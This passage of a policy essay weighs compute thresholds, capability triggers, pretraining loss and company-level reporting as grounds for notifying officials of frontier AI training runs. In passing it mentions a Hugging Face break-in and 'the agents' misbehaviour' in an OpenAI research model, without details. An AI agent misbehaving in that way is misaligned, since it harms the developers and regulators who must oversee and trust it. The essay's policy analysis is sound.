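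Low compute figures also worry people who want countries to agree on limits to AI. Some proposals would let everyone share new training methods, on the theory that inspectors could watch all the data centres large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored data centres may already be large enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that techniques from 2026 cut the compute needed to about a third, so a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still take 10²⁶. If he is right, inspectors have less margin than they thought but can still find the largest projects.

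### Lower thresholds and other triggers

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, the same as the EU's. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds.

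David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has campaigned against this. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argues leading models use about 100 times as much compute as the threshold, and that the costs would fall on small developers. In October he warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

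Kaplan's figures weaken the first part of that argument. The largest models may well use 10²⁷ FLOP, but if others near the frontier use less than 10²⁶, they are within roughly a factor of ten of the lower threshold. Sacks's point about cost is stronger. With the chips in the earlier example, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the price will probably fall.

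But most of the burden comes from the other duties that a threshold triggers, such as audits and safety frameworks. Filling in a short form is little work for a company that has spent $14 million on a training run. Lawmakers could require a notice at 10²⁵ FLOP and reserve the other duties for larger runs or for models that turn out to be dangerous.

Capability triggers would identify dangerous models directly. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). The EU already combines compute and capability triggers, since the Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users. But a developer can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, so a capability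 trigger can't give notice before training. It also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to set common limits, pausing at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute count does not. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models could therefore have the same loss but very different abilities.

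If the rules applied to whole companies, no one would have to classify each model. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI research would have to report regularly on all of it, including many small runs that together produce a breakthrough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three things such a report might cover: how much of the research AI does itself, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

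A company-level rule could miss a small firm with a very efficient method and would burden a large one that does little advanced work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert panel whose work led to SB 53, was sceptical of thresholds based only on the developer. It preferred compute to other measures of a model's cost, but recommended combining it with further criteria. Compute remains useful for deciding who must give notice, even if it is a poor measure of danger, because it is the only one of these measures that a developer can state before a run begins and a data centre can check afterwards.

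### What officials would learn from a notice

A notice tells officials that a training run exists, roughly how large it is and who is responsible for it, so they know whom to call. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained after the Hugging Face break-in that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A notice about OpenAI's research model would have told the Commission months earlier that the model was coming, but it would not have mentioned the agents' misbehaviour, which nobody knew about when the training began.

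An official cannot tell from a notice whether a training run is safe or permitted. No ethics committee or similar body approves training runs, so the only violation a notification system can expose by itself is a failure to notify.

Companies may still present a notice as official approval, as the stem-cell clinics did with their entries on ClinicalTrials.gov. If the Commission publishes its list of models, it should warn, as trial registries do, that a listing is not an endorsement.
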